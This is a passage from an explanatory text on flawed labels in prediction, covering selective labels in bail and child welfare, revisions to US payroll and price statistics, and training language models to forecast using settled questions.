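*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) analyses this process mathematically, including how crimes that officers discover interact with crimes that residents report. Suppose residents of each area also report 100 offences a year, wherever the officers are. The totals become 400 in the east and 300 in the west, and allocating officers in proportion reduces the number in the east from 60 to 57, then to 55, and eventually to about 50. This correction works only if residents of both areas report crime at similar rates. If eastern residents report 150 offences and western residents 50, the allocation moves towards 75 officers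 in the east and 25 in the west, even though offending is equal.

A developer who knows where the officers were can adjust for their locations. In the version without residents' reports, dividing recorded offences by the number of officers gives five per officer in both areas. Ensign and colleagues proposed a related adjustment, which gives less weight to crimes that police discover in places they visit more often.

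Child welfare can have a similar loop. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes a threshold above which screening in (opening an investigation) is "mandatory", and an investigation gives officials a chance to find grounds for removal. Suppose judges remove 10% of the children whose families the county investigates and 1% of other children. Raising a group's investigation rate from 40% to 60% would then raise its removal rate from 4.6% to 6.4%, with no change in how parents treat their children.

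The first version of the tool avoided part of this problem by estimating the risk of removal if the county investigated. But an investigation also leaves a record, so if a model uses a family's past contact with the agency as an input, an investigation that finds nothing wrong could still raise the family's next score.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Bail data don't show whether a jailed defendant would have missed his court date if released. Researchers call this problem *selective labels*. It also occurs in lending, where nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and in medicine, where a patient who is never tested gets no diagnosis. Forecasting sites create a similar gap in their data when they annul a question.

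In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain that the developer wants the probability that a defendant with certain characteristics would miss his court date, but a model trained on such data learns that probability only for defendants whom a judge was willing to release. The two probabilities differ if the judge knew something that the data omit.

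For example, suppose 100 defendants have the same age, charge and criminal record. Fifty come to the bail hearing with relatives who promise to bring them back to court, and 10% of these would miss their court date if released. The other 50 come alone, and 40% of them would miss it. The judge releases only the first 50. The data doesn't record the relatives' presence, so a model trained on the released defendants' outcomes predicts a 10% risk for all 100. A court that relied on the model to release all 100 would expect 10 missed dates and get 25.

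### Using lenient and strict judges

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues proposed a way to compare a model with judges in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their method, called *contraction*, works best where courts assign cases at random and some judges release more people than others. Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 miss their court date. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 112 miss it. The comparison has four steps:

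1. Take the 900 defendants whom the lenient judge released, because their outcomes are known.
2. Rank them by the model's estimate of their risk.
3. Remove the 200 with the highest estimates, as if the model had jailed them. This leaves 700 free, the same number as the strict judge released.
4. Count the missed court dates among these 700 and compare the total with the strict judge's 112.

If 90 of the 200 riskiest defendants missed their court date, 90 missed dates remain among the other 700. The model's choices lead to 22 fewer missed dates than the strict judge's, with the same number of people in jail. Random assignment makes this a fair comparison because the two groups of 1,000 are alike on average, even in ways the data don't record. The researcher also doesn't have to guess how the 100 defendants the lenient judge jailed would have behaved.

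But in this example, the lenient judge chose the first 100 people to jail, perhaps using information the model lacked, and the model chose only the next 200. A model deciding every case might release some of the first 100, and the data contain no outcomes for them. For the same reason, contraction can't evaluate a policy that releases more people than the most lenient judge did.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied these ideas to New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They estimated that an algorithm could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. These estimates relied on assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which the researchers checked partly by comparing lenient and strict judges.

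The economist Ashesh Rambachan later estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics (Courthouse News, *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?*). A judge may have aims besides preventing misconduct, such as keeping a parent at home with a child, so a better forecast doesn't always mean a better decision.

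Contraction depends on judges making different decisions, and recent evidence suggests that they do. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) modelled individual bail judges' decisions. Age was important for every judge, outstanding warrants for most, and race for only some.

### Ranges instead of single estimates

Economists call a randomly assigned judge an *instrumental variable* because the judge affects the decision but is otherwise unrelated to how the defendant would behave. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) describes the usual calculation, which divides the difference in outcomes by the difference in decisions. In the example, the lenient judge released 200 more people and had 68 more missed court dates, which gives 68/200 = 34%.

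This is the rate among people whom only the lenient judge would release, provided that the strict judge wouldn't release anyone whom the lenient judge would jail. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) cites data from panels where several judges decide the same case. A judge from the most lenient tenth was lenient when a judge from the rest was not in 3.8% of cases, and the reverse happened in 0.6%. The assumption is therefore not strictly true, but most disagreements go the expected way. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues warn that when a court has many judges with few cases each, each judge's measured leniency is noisy, which can bias the result. They recommend an estimator designed to remove this bias.

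Applying the 34% to all defendants needs a much stronger assumption. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) shows that hidden information must not make the cases where the choice of judge matters most riskier or safer than the rest. The example fails this condition. Even if all 100 people whom the lenient judge jailed would have missed their court date, the total would be 280 missed dates among 1,000 defendants, so the overall rate can't be above 28%.

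The same reasoning gives a range for each judge:

| Judge | Known missed dates per 1,000 defendants | Defendants with unknown outcomes | Lowest possible rate if everyone went free | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 180 | 100 | 18% | 28% |
| Strict | 112 | 300 | 11.2% | 41.2% |

Random assignment makes the true rate the same for both groups, apart from chance, so it must lie where the two ranges overlap, from 18% to 28%. Chen and colleagues prove that no narrower range is possible under their assumptions, because every value from 18% to 28% is consistent with the data. In this example, the strict judge's cases don't narrow the range. But if one judge is lenient with drug charges and another with theft, calculating the range separately for each charge uses the most informative judge for each.

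Chen and colleagues then train a classifier to minimise its worst possible error within these ranges. If a defendant's risk could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, predicting "yes" has the smaller worst-case error, and that defendant gets a low weight in training because the evidence is weak. They tested the method on 10,459 home loans with known repayment records, using ten simulated loan officers to hide some of the outcomes. Its advantage over ordinary training grew as the officers relied more on hidden information. It also did better than the method based on the exact formula, even in a simulation designed to satisfy the formula's assumption. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the formula requires a ratio that is hard to estimate.

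Researchers can narrow the range further by assuming a limit on how much the missing cases differ from the observed ones, as in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022). Of the defendants the lenient judge released, 20% missed their court date. If the rate for jailed defendants would have been 0 to 20 percentage points higher, the overall rate is between 20% and 22%. The paper applies this method to personal loans at an Australian bank. An analysis that ignored hidden information suggested that a credit score was more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. The paper calculates how strong the hidden differences would have to be for this gap to disappear, so readers can judge whether differences of that size are plausible.

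Some decisions can be made without the missing labels. US employment law can make a selection procedure unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer equally well with less discriminatory effect. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies whether such alternatives exist. It measures accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. In some cases, its method can produce an algorithm that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

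### Several errors in one label

A label can be both a poor proxy and missing for some cases. Guerdan and colleagues use causal diagrams to separate these problems. *Measurement error* is a difference between the recorded outcome and the one of interest. *Intervention effects* occur when the institution's decision changes the outcome. *Selection* determines which outcomes are available, and it is harder to correct for when decision-makers use information that isn't in the data.

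A made-up child welfare example shows how the errors combine. A county receives 1,000 reports that look identical in its data. It wants to know how many of the children would suffer serious neglect if it did nothing. The true number is 200. Call workers hear details that the data omit and screen in 500 of the reports, including those about 150 of the 200 children. The county's help prevents neglect in 50 of those 150 cases. Judges then remove 60 of the 100 screened-in children who still suffer neglect and 20 of the other 400.

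| Quantity | Children | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Would suffer neglect without the county's help | 200 of 1,000 | 20% |
| Would suffer neglect without help, among screened-in reports | 150 of 500 | 30% |
| Suffer neglect despite the county's help | 100 of 500 | 20% |
| Removed by a judge | 80 of 500 | 16% |

A model trained on removals among screened-in reports would learn a rate of 16%, but the rate the county wanted to estimate is 20%. Selection raises the rate by 10 percentage points, the county's help lowers it by 10, and measurement error lowers it by another 4. Correcting only some of these problems can make the estimate worse. If the developer corrected for measurement error and the effect of the county's help but not for selection, the estimate would rise from 16% to 30%, which is further from 20%.

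Intervention effects can also hide the people a programme helps most. If the county's help always works for a certain kind of family, the data will show almost no neglect in such families. A model trained on the data would give them low risk scores, and the county might stop helping them. Bail is different because the court wants to know how defendants would behave if released, and the data show this for those it did release.

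Research on how people work with AI has mostly left these problems out. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on decisions made with an algorithm's help. In 66 of those experiments, the researchers treated the recorded label as the outcome of interest, gave people and the algorithm the same information, and assumed that decisions didn't affect outcomes.

### Cases that every decision-maker treats alike

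Comparing judges works only where they disagree. If every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, no one sees what those defendants do when released, so their risk could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. More data from the same judges won't narrow that range. A model will still produce a risk estimate for such a defendant, but only by extrapolating from other kinds of defendants, whom some judges released.

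De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using human experts' agreement as a label. They train a model to predict what the experts will decide. Where the model gives less than a 5% chance that the experts will make the decision that reveals the outcome, the researchers record the experts' implied prediction as if it were the true outcome. For instance, if call workers almost always dismiss a certain kind of report, the label for those reports becomes "no removal". The researchers then train the final model on these labels and the observed outcomes.

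They tested the method on Allegheny data, using only the first report about each of 47,305 children. The method made little difference to overall accuracy, probably because workers rarely dismissed a type of report so consistently. It helped much more when the researchers altered the data so that every confident dismissal was correct. A model trained only on observed outcomes then gave some of the dismissed reports high scores, and tests on the observed cases alone did not reveal the problem. But this second result assumes that the workers' agreement is correct, and a developer would need to know whether it is.

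De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a misconception or a bias. In that case, the method turns their error into a training label. Experts may also agree because a rule leaves them no choice. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants charged with murder may be ineligible for release. A judge who jails a defendant under such a rule hasn't predicted that the defendant would miss his court date, so the decision is poor evidence that he would.

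The remaining option is to make some different decisions and observe the results. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* studies how to balance what an institution learns this way against the resulting losses or harm. In the simplest case, the best policy is to accept cases fairly freely at first and become stricter as outcomes accumulate. A bank can experiment by approving some doubtful loans and absorbing the losses. A child welfare agency could investigate a random sample of the reports that its workers always dismiss, but this would subject families to investigations that no worker thought necessary. A court would have to release defendants whom every judge considers dangerous.

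## Official statistics and their revisions

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes at least four estimates of US employment for each month, and each one replaces the last. Economists call the version of a statistic that was current on a given date a *vintage*. A question such as "Did employers add at least 50,000 jobs in June 2025?" can resolve yes under one vintage and no under the next, even though the number of people at work that June is the same.

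### How the bureau makes the payroll figure

Each month the bureau asks about 121,000 businesses and government agencies how many people were on their payroll in the pay period that included the 12th. According to *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions* (Congressional Research Service, 2025), the first estimate usually comes out on the first Friday of the next month, after only 10 to 16 days of collecting answers. In 2024 about 60% of participating employers had replied by then. Late replies raised the share to 89% for the second estimate, published one month after the first, and 91% for the third, published a month after that.

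The bureau also adjusts for seasonal patterns, such as ski resorts opening and closing. It uses a model to estimate the net effect of businesses opening and closing, because new businesses aren't in the sample yet and closed ones don't respond. The model usually makes early estimates more accurate, but it can make them worse when the economy is changing fast.

Once a year, the bureau replaces its estimate for March with a nearly complete count, called the benchmark. *BLS Establishment Survey National Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2024 Benchmarks* (2025) explains that most of the count comes from unemployment insurance tax records, which cover about 97% of payroll jobs. The count corrects only the March figure, so the bureau assumes that the error built up steadily since the previous March and spreads it evenly across the twelve monthly changes. If the survey had overcounted by 600,000,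 each monthly change would fall by 50,000, even if the whole error had arisen in one month. For the following April to December, the bureau adds the survey's monthly changes to the corrected March level, then corrects those months again a year later.

The benchmark can also be wrong. For March 2022, the bureau found mistakes in the tax records covering services for elderly and disabled people, and substituted an estimate about 83,000 jobs higher.

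Job estimates for four months of 2025 show how much official figures can change. The first three estimates come from a Bureau of Labor Statistics table, and the last column comes from the benchmark the bureau published in February 2026. The numbers are monthly changes in thousands of jobs.

| Month | First estimate | Second | Third | After the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 143 | 125 | 111 | −48 |
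| May 2025 | 139 | 144 | 19 | 13 |
| June 2025 | 147 | 14 | −13 | −20 |
| August 2025 | 22 | −4 | −26 | −70 |

The survey is also too small to settle many questions about a single month. A monthly change in jobs must reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant. The loss of 6,000 jobs reported for November 2026 was 96,000 below what economists had expected, a gap smaller than that threshold, so the economists could have been right. The same report revised September and October down by a total of 78,000 jobs, according to PBS News. Econbrowser's *The Employment Release and Business Cycle Indicators* (2026) notes that later revisions could easily turn November's loss into a gain.

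### Four totals for one year

In September 2025 the bureau published a preliminary benchmark revision of −911,000 jobs for March 2025, in a release quoted by FlowingData. The final revision was −862,000, or −898,000 after seasonal adjustment. The first of these is comparable with the preliminary figure, which was not seasonally adjusted. The final revision was 0.5% of all payroll jobs, compared with an average of 0.2% in either direction over the previous ten years, according to the bureau's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026). The preliminary revision for March 2026 is much smaller, at −79,000, and the final one is due in February 2027, according to *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026).

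Now suppose a forecasting question asked whether US employers added more than 500,000 jobs in 2025. The answer depends on which figures the resolver adds up:

| Figures used | Jobs added in 2025 | More than 500,000? |
|---|---|---|
| The earliest estimate for each month | 1,208,000 | Yes |
| All estimates as they stood just before the benchmark | 584,000 | Yes |
| After the benchmark of 11 February 2026 | 181,000 | No |
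| After the report of 6 March 2026 | 116,000 | No |

The last change came from December alone, which the bureau revised from a gain of 48,000 to a loss of 17,000. A forecaster who had given a probability of 0.9 would have a Brier score of 0.01 if the question resolved just before the benchmark and 0.81 if it resolved just after.

The job gain for 2025 isn't final. If the March 2026 benchmark revision stays at −79,000 and the bureau spreads it evenly over twelve months, the nine months that fall in 2025 will lower that year's gain by about 59,000 jobs. That would leave a gain of about 57,000, before any change to the seasonal adjustment.

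Question writers also have to distinguish the number of jobs from the growth in jobs. The survey had overcounted jobs by 626,000 in December 2024, 898,000 in March 2025 and 1,029,000 in December 2025. The benchmark corrected these levels, but it cut growth during 2025 by only 403,000, the difference between the two December overcounts. The Washington Examiner's headline *Payroll jobs number revised down by over a million for 2025* presumably refers to the December 2025 level, but a reader could easily take it to mean growth over the year.

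### First releases, final values and mixtures

According to the first estimates, employers added at least 50,000 jobs in 10 of 11 months in 2025, excluding October, which had no first release. According to the figures as they stood in March 2026, they did so in only 4 of the 11.

A model trained on first releases would learn that such questions nearly always resolve yes, which is what a trader needs if the contract settles on the morning of the release. To predict first releases well, the model should also learn how early respondents differ from late ones and what the bureau assumes about new businesses. A model trained on the later figures would come closer to learning how many people had jobs, though it would also learn the effects of the straight-line correction. Its developer would have to wait 11 to 22 months for the labels to go through their last benchmark.

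Training a model on a mix of labels from first releases and later figures, without recording which is which, makes it wrong about both. If half the labels came from each set, the yes rate would be 64%, which is 27 percentage points too low for first releases and 27 too high for the later figures.

A developer who downloads the current series can produce such a mixture by accident. A download on 5 December 2026 would contain a first estimate for November, a second for October, a third for September, and older months that have been through one or two benchmark revisions. If early estimates run high, as they did in 2025, the newest months will look stronger than they turn out to be. A model given the date could learn to predict an upturn that later revisions will erase.

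Revised figures can also leak later information into a model's inputs. On 1 July 2025, someone forecasting June's payrolls would have read that employers added 139,000 jobs in May. The current series puts May at 13,000. A model given the revised figure for a question dated 1 July has later evidence that hiring had almost stopped. Filtering news articles by date doesn't remove this evidence from a table whose old values have been overwritten.

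A *real-time dataset* avoids both problems by keeping every vintage. Each number has two dates, the month it describes and the day it came out. The Federal Reserve Banks of Philadelphia and St. Louis keep such archives for payrolls, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Revisions to Payroll Employment Gains in Historical Context*. A developer can take inputs from the vintage available on the forecast date and labels from one fixed vintage, such as the third estimate, and state that choice in the question.

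### News and noise

Whether first releases are good substitutes for final values depends on why the two differ. Let A be the first release and B the final figure. Revisions are *news* if B = A + n, where nobody could have predicted n from A or anything else known at the time. They are *noise* if A = B + e, where e is an error unrelated to B.

The best forecast of the final figure is the first release if revisions are news, but lies between the first release and the average if they are noise. Suppose, in the noise case, that final monthly growth averages 100,000 with a standard deviation of 80,000, and the error in the first release has a standard deviation of 60,000. The best forecast then moves from the average toward the first release by 80²/(80² + 60²) = 0.64 of the gap between them. A first release of 200,000 implies a final figure of about 164,000, so anyone who knew this could predict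 a downward revision.

In *News or Noise?* (1986), Mankiw and Shapiro tested whether revisions to US gross national product could be forecast. The revisions were large. If the first estimate showed no growth in a quarter, the 80% confidence interval for the final annual rate ran from −2.8% to +2.8%. But Mankiw and Shapiro found that the revisions could not be forecast, so the first estimates made efficient use of what was known when they came out. An estimate can therefore be inaccurate even if no one could have improved it at the time.

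Even an efficient first release can mislead a model trained on yes-or-no questions. Suppose a forecaster expects 100,000 jobs, the question is whether the figure will exceed 50,000, and all uncertainties are normally distributed. If the revision is news, and the standard deviation is 50,000 for the first release around the forecast and 60,000 for the revision, then the final figure has a standard deviation of about 78,000. The first release has an 84% chance of exceeding the threshold, but the final figure has only a 74% chance, so a model trained on first releases would be overconfident about final values. If the revision instead removes noise, the standard deviations of the first and final figures swap, and the model would predict 74% when the final figure exceeds the threshold 84% of the time.

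Recent payroll revisions look too one-sided to be pure news. The third estimate was lower than the first in all 11 months of 2025 that had a first release, although the benchmark contributed to the last two cuts. Unusual Whales' *Jobs reports revised down in 16 of 20 months, erasing 793,000 jobs* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, extends the count into 2026. If each month's revision were independent and equally likely to be up or down, at least 16 cuts in 20 months would happen about 0.6% of the time.

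That calculation overstates the evidence, because it was done only after people had noticed the run, and because neighbouring months share seasonal factors and late-reporting employers. The pattern also reverses. In 2021 the third estimate was higher than the first in 11 months of 12, and the average revision was +159,000. Since 2003 the average has been close to zero, at +8,000. A forecaster who had learned from 2021 to add jobs to every first release would have made worse forecasts in 2025. Revisions may be partly predictable within a run, but only for someone who can tell whether the run is upward or downward.

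### The missing month

The government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025 left October without an unemployment rate because the bureau never carried out that month's household survey. The bureau also cancelled the release of October's consumer price index. It could still collect October's job numbers because employers keep payroll records, and it published them with November's. O'Trakoun notes in *Phantom Figures* (2025) that the monthly unemployment rate had appeared without a break since 1948 and the price index since 1921.

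The bureau still needed October prices to calculate November's index. In *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*, it explains that its software normally fills in a missing price from the price changes of similar items in the same month. With no October survey prices, the software used the last price collected instead. The bureau chose not to write a new method in a hurry, partly because people might have seen this as manipulating the data.

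For most goods and services, this meant carrying September's prices into October. November's prices then brought the index back to the right level, but the change recorded for November covered two months. The rent index took longer to correct. The bureau divides its rental sample into six groups and visits each group every six months, taking the sixth root of the six-month change as the change for one month. It carried the October group's rents forward from April, which gave a rent increase of zero for October.

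If rents were rising by 0.3% a month, the rent index would have been 0.3% too low from October 2025 to March 2026. In April 2026 the bureau visited the October group again and in effect took the sixth root of a twelve-month change. In this example, that gives an increase of 0.6% for April and returns the index to its correct level. But the index for November 2025 is still too low, so rent inflation for the year to November 2026 will look about 0.3 percentage points too high.

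Turtel and colleagues used a question about a 4.0% yearly rise in prices. Its answer depended on the March 2026 report, in which the rent index was still too low. If rents make up a third of the price index, the missing rent increase would lower the yearly rate by about 0.1 percentage points, enough to turn a true 4.0% into a published 3.9%.

Contracts and forecasting questions that depended on the missing numbers needed a fallback. Under the rules for inflation-linked US Treasury bonds, the Treasury substitutes a number based on the last available twelve-month change if an index isn't published in time. If a forecasting question has no such rule, the resolver has to annul it or choose a substitute.

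The bureau used two substitutes for October's prices. First, it carried prices forward, which implies that they did not rise in October. When it calculated seasonal factors, it instead used the geometric mean of the September and November indexes, which implies that half of the two-month change happened in October. If prices rose over the two months, the question "Did consumer prices rise in October 2025?" would resolve no by the first method and yes by the second.

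The official unemployment rate had no good substitute. O'Trakoun looked at the share of insured workers claiming unemployment benefits, which usually moves with the official rate but had stayed flat while that rate rose, possibly because new entrants to the workforce and people who have used up their benefits can't claim.

Annulling the affected questions would leave out October, which had the largest payroll loss of 2025, at 140,000 jobs after the benchmark revision.

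### The dismissal of the commissioner

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported weak hiring for July and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs (USAFacts, *Ask an Analyst*). President Donald Trump dismissed the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and said the report included "rigged" numbers (Economic Policy Institute, *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*). He offered no evidence for the claim (Lucia Mutikani, Reuters, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*).

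Trump first nominated E. J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation and a frequent critic of the bureau. Antoni had argued for publishing jobs data quarterly instead of monthly, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses*. Economists across the political spectrum objected, and the White House withdrew the nomination, Fox Business reports in *Trump picks veteran staffer to head Bureau of Labor Statistics*. Trump then nominated Brett Matsumoto, who had worked at the bureau since 2015. At his confirmation hearing, Matsumoto said he did not believe the bureau had fabricated data, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. The Senate confirmed him 51 to 47, and he took office on 11 August 2026.

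The revisions that led to the dismissal have an ordinary explanation. The Congressional Research Service found that nearly half of them came from government employers, mostly in state and local education, and that these employers often report late. Fox Business notes that career economists compile the figures without the commissioner's input.

Later data allow a more direct test. If somebody had rigged the summer's figures to look weak, better information should have raised them, but the bureau lowered the figures for May, June and July again. Those cuts are only modest evidence against rigging because they came from the same survey and models. The tax records are more independent because employers file them with state agencies. The preliminary March 2026 benchmark, which is based on those records, covers the year that includes that summer and suggests that the survey overcounted jobs by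 79,000.

### Revision and bias

Frequent revisions show that early estimates are imprecise. The payroll survey also has some *bias* in the statistical sense, meaning that its errors don't average out to zero. Nine of the twelve benchmark revisions from March 2014 to March 2025 were downward, and the average revision was about −152,000, or 0.1% of payroll jobs. A method that slightly overestimates employment at new businesses could cause this without anyone intending it.

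Political bias is a stronger claim, but researchers can test for it in much the same way as news and noise. If officials tilted first releases to help one party, knowing which party held the White House would help to predict the revisions. Twelve benchmarks show no consistent tilt towards either party, though they are too few to rule out a small one. The survey overcounted jobs in the two years to March 2025, mostly while Joe Biden was president. But in 2021, also under Biden, the first releases understated job growth by an average of 159,000 a month, and the benchmark for March 2022 added another 506,000 jobs. The benchmark for March 2019, during Trump's first term, removed 489,000.

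This test can detect a bias only if later vintages correct it. If officials altered every vintage, researchers would have to compare the bureau's figures with records the bureau doesn't control, such as state tax files or private payroll data.

The bureau has other problems unrelated to rigging. The department's inspector general found that the bureau had released inflation and jobs data at improper times in 2024 and still needed better safeguards (Revell, 2026, *BLS took steps to fix data release failures*). The share of selected employers who agree to take part and provide data fell from about 58% before 2020 to 43% in 2024. The Congressional Research Service says this decline isn't the cause of the monthly revisions but may affect the benchmarks.

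In February 2026 the bureau also changed its model of business openings and closures to use current survey data every month. If the change works, first releases will need smaller corrections, and an AI model that learned from 2025 data to predict large downward revisions will predict revisions that don't happen.

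## Training when the ruling comes late

The first payroll estimate comes out about a week after the month ends, and even that is too slow for ordinary reinforcement learning. In their comparison of scoring rules, Turtel and colleagues updated their model 200 times, each time using forecasts from the model's current version. A program can make an update every few minutes if it already has the answers. If the researchers had asked about live events and waited for each batch of answers, the 200 updates would have taken 49 years with events 90 days away, and nearly four years with events seven days away.

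Developers could save the model's forecasts and score them when the rulings come in. But by then the model might reason differently from the version that made the forecasts, and a newer model would probably have replaced it.

### Replaying settled questions

The usual solution, which Turtel and colleagues also used, is replay. The model forecasts events that have already settled, with all later news hidden. The events must come after the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date when its original training data end. Because the outcomes are known, the training program can score the forecasts, update the model and go straight to the next question.

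Four projects have trained language models to predict events. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used questions from Polymarket and questions written by a language model. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) turned news articles into questions with short written answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) had a second, fixed language model read later news and decide each outcome without seeing the forecasts. Mantic's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, which Thinking Machines Lab published in March 2026, describes training on questions about whether an event would happen before a given date.

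| Project | Settled questions used for training | Model | Reward | Result on later questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 10,000 from Polymarket and 100,000 generated | A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 | Brier score | Brier score fell from 0.215 to 0.190 |
| Chandak and colleagues | About 52,000 from news and 2,000 from the forecasting site Metaculus | Qwen3-8B | Accuracy plus Brier score | Better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B |
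| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | 5,120 generated from news | Qwen3-32B | Logarithmic score | Brier score on Metaculus questions fell from 0.247 to 0.179 |
| Mantic | About 10,000 generated | GPT-OSS-120B | Brier score | Metaculus score rose from 38.6 to 45.8 |

The projects used different test questions, so these results can't be used to rank them. Some of the starting points were also weak. The untrained Qwen3-32B scored 0.247, hardly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. On Mantic's scale, always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, but always answering 18.8%, the share of yes outcomes in the previous tournament, scores 22.3.

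The score of 0.190 in the first row comes from combining seven forecasts for each question, which may account for part of the improvement. Polymarket's prices scored 0.151 on the same questions, so the trained model was still well behind the market.

An earlier experiment supports the idea that models learn from the outcomes and not just from practice with the format. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) compared two models trained on real outcomes with copies trained on randomised outcomes. The models trained on real outcomes were 7–10% more accurate than both the copies and the untrained originals.

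### Choosing the reward

For questions with written answers, the Brier reward can discourage guessing. In the version Chandak and colleagues tested, a correct answer with confidence q earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 on average, even if the model honestly reports 10% confidence. Writing "Unknown" with zero confidence earns 0, and a model trained on this reward wrote "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding one point for a correct answer raises the average for that 10% answer to 0.11 without changing the best confidence to report. With this change, the trained model wrote "Unknown" only about 4% of the time, and its accuracy improved.

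For yes-or-no questions, Mantic found training more stable with the Brier score than with the logarithmic score, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The logarithmic score is also more sensitive to wrong rulings, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows mathematically. If a resolver wrongly records a yes for 1% of events that never happen, forecasting 0.1% instead of 1% worsens the logarithmic score by an average of 0.014 per question, but the Brier score by less than 0.0001. The choice of score may matter less than having outcomes to train on. Even the least effective of the five rules that Turtel and colleagues compared lowered the model's Brier score from 0.186 to 0.173.

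### Agents that do their own research

In these four projects, the model being trained forecast from articles or summaries that another system had already collected. Newer replay environments let the model do its own research. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines 1,568 settled Polymarket events with 18.8 million dated news articles. At several dates before each event is settled, the model can search and read articles published by then, run calculations, and give a probability for every possible answer.

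All 12 models they tested forecast better with these tools than without them, but none matched the market. The best model had a Brier score of 0.546, compared with 0.498 for market prices (lower is better). These scores are summed over all possible answers, so they range from 0 to 2, and giving every answer an equal probability scores 0.771. The researchers also trained a smaller model to imitate a larger one's research. Its score improved from 0.924 to 0.749, which is only slightly better than equal probabilities.

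Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, used the same environment for reinforcement learning. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 events and rewarded its forecast at each date, for a total of 3,965 training tasks. Its score improved from 0.731 to 0.626 (lower is better). When they trained on only one date per event, the score was 0.668. The extra dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks before settlement, which are usually the hardest.

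Using several dates per event gets more training out of each late ruling, but if the market settles an event wrongly, all of the roughly four forecasts about it receive the wrong reward.

The researchers then tested whether the trained model was finding better evidence or making better use of it. Every reader scored 0.011 to 0.016 better with the articles the trained model found than with those the untrained model found. When both models read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. Most of the gain therefore came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities.

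They also explain why some earlier training runs produced extreme forecasts. Many training programs subtract the group's average reward from each reward and then divide by the group's standard deviation. In large groups, this division pushes the model toward giving each outcome a probability proportional to q/σ, where q is the outcome's real probability and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards if that outcome happened.

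Suppose an event has a 10% chance and the model's forecasts cluster around 10%. Under the Brier score, the rewards vary about nine times as much if the event happens as if it doesn't. Dividing the rewards by their spread therefore cuts the relative weight of cases where the event happens to about one ninth, and training pushes the forecasts towards (0.1/9)/(0.1/9 + 0.9) ≈ 1.2%. As the forecasts fall, this target falls further. In the 2025 Polymarket experiment, Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3% of forecasts were within ten percentage points of 0 or 100% with this division, compared with 7.9% without it.

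### How later knowledge gets in

Replay tests forecasting only if the model didn't learn the answer in its original training, and developers can't always tell whether it did. Chandak and colleagues found no official knowledge cutoff for the Qwen3 models, which gave inconsistent dates when asked. The researchers trained them on events up to April 2025, when the models were released, so some of the training may have rewarded memory. The test questions were about later events, so memory can't explain the results.

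*Future-as-Label* also used a Qwen3 model, but its test forecasts start in February 2025, before the model's release. The untrained model's score of 0.247 suggests it didn't remember many of the answers. The training run in *ALPHABET* avoids this problem because all its events took place after GLM-4.5-Air was released.

Search results are another source of leaks. A search engine with a date filter can return an old article that its publisher has since updated, and later events can affect which articles appear first. Revised statistical tables cause similar leaks. Chandak and colleagues used fixed monthly snapshots of the news and gave the model only articles from at least a month before the settlement date.

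A question can also reveal its own outcome. Chandak and colleagues told the model that wrote their questions not to include the answer, but more than 40% of the questions they selected contained it. Training on the uncorrected questions made the forecasting model less accurate, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question.

Outcomes from the training questions can also leak into the test. The training forecasts in *Future-as-Label* run until 30 January 2025, and the test forecasts begin on 1 February. Some training questions may have settled several weeks later, which could have taught the model about events in the test period. Turtel and colleagues (2025) prevented this by starting the test after the last training question had settled. They also used each training question only once, because on a second pass the model would already have learned the outcomes.

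### Which questions get an answer

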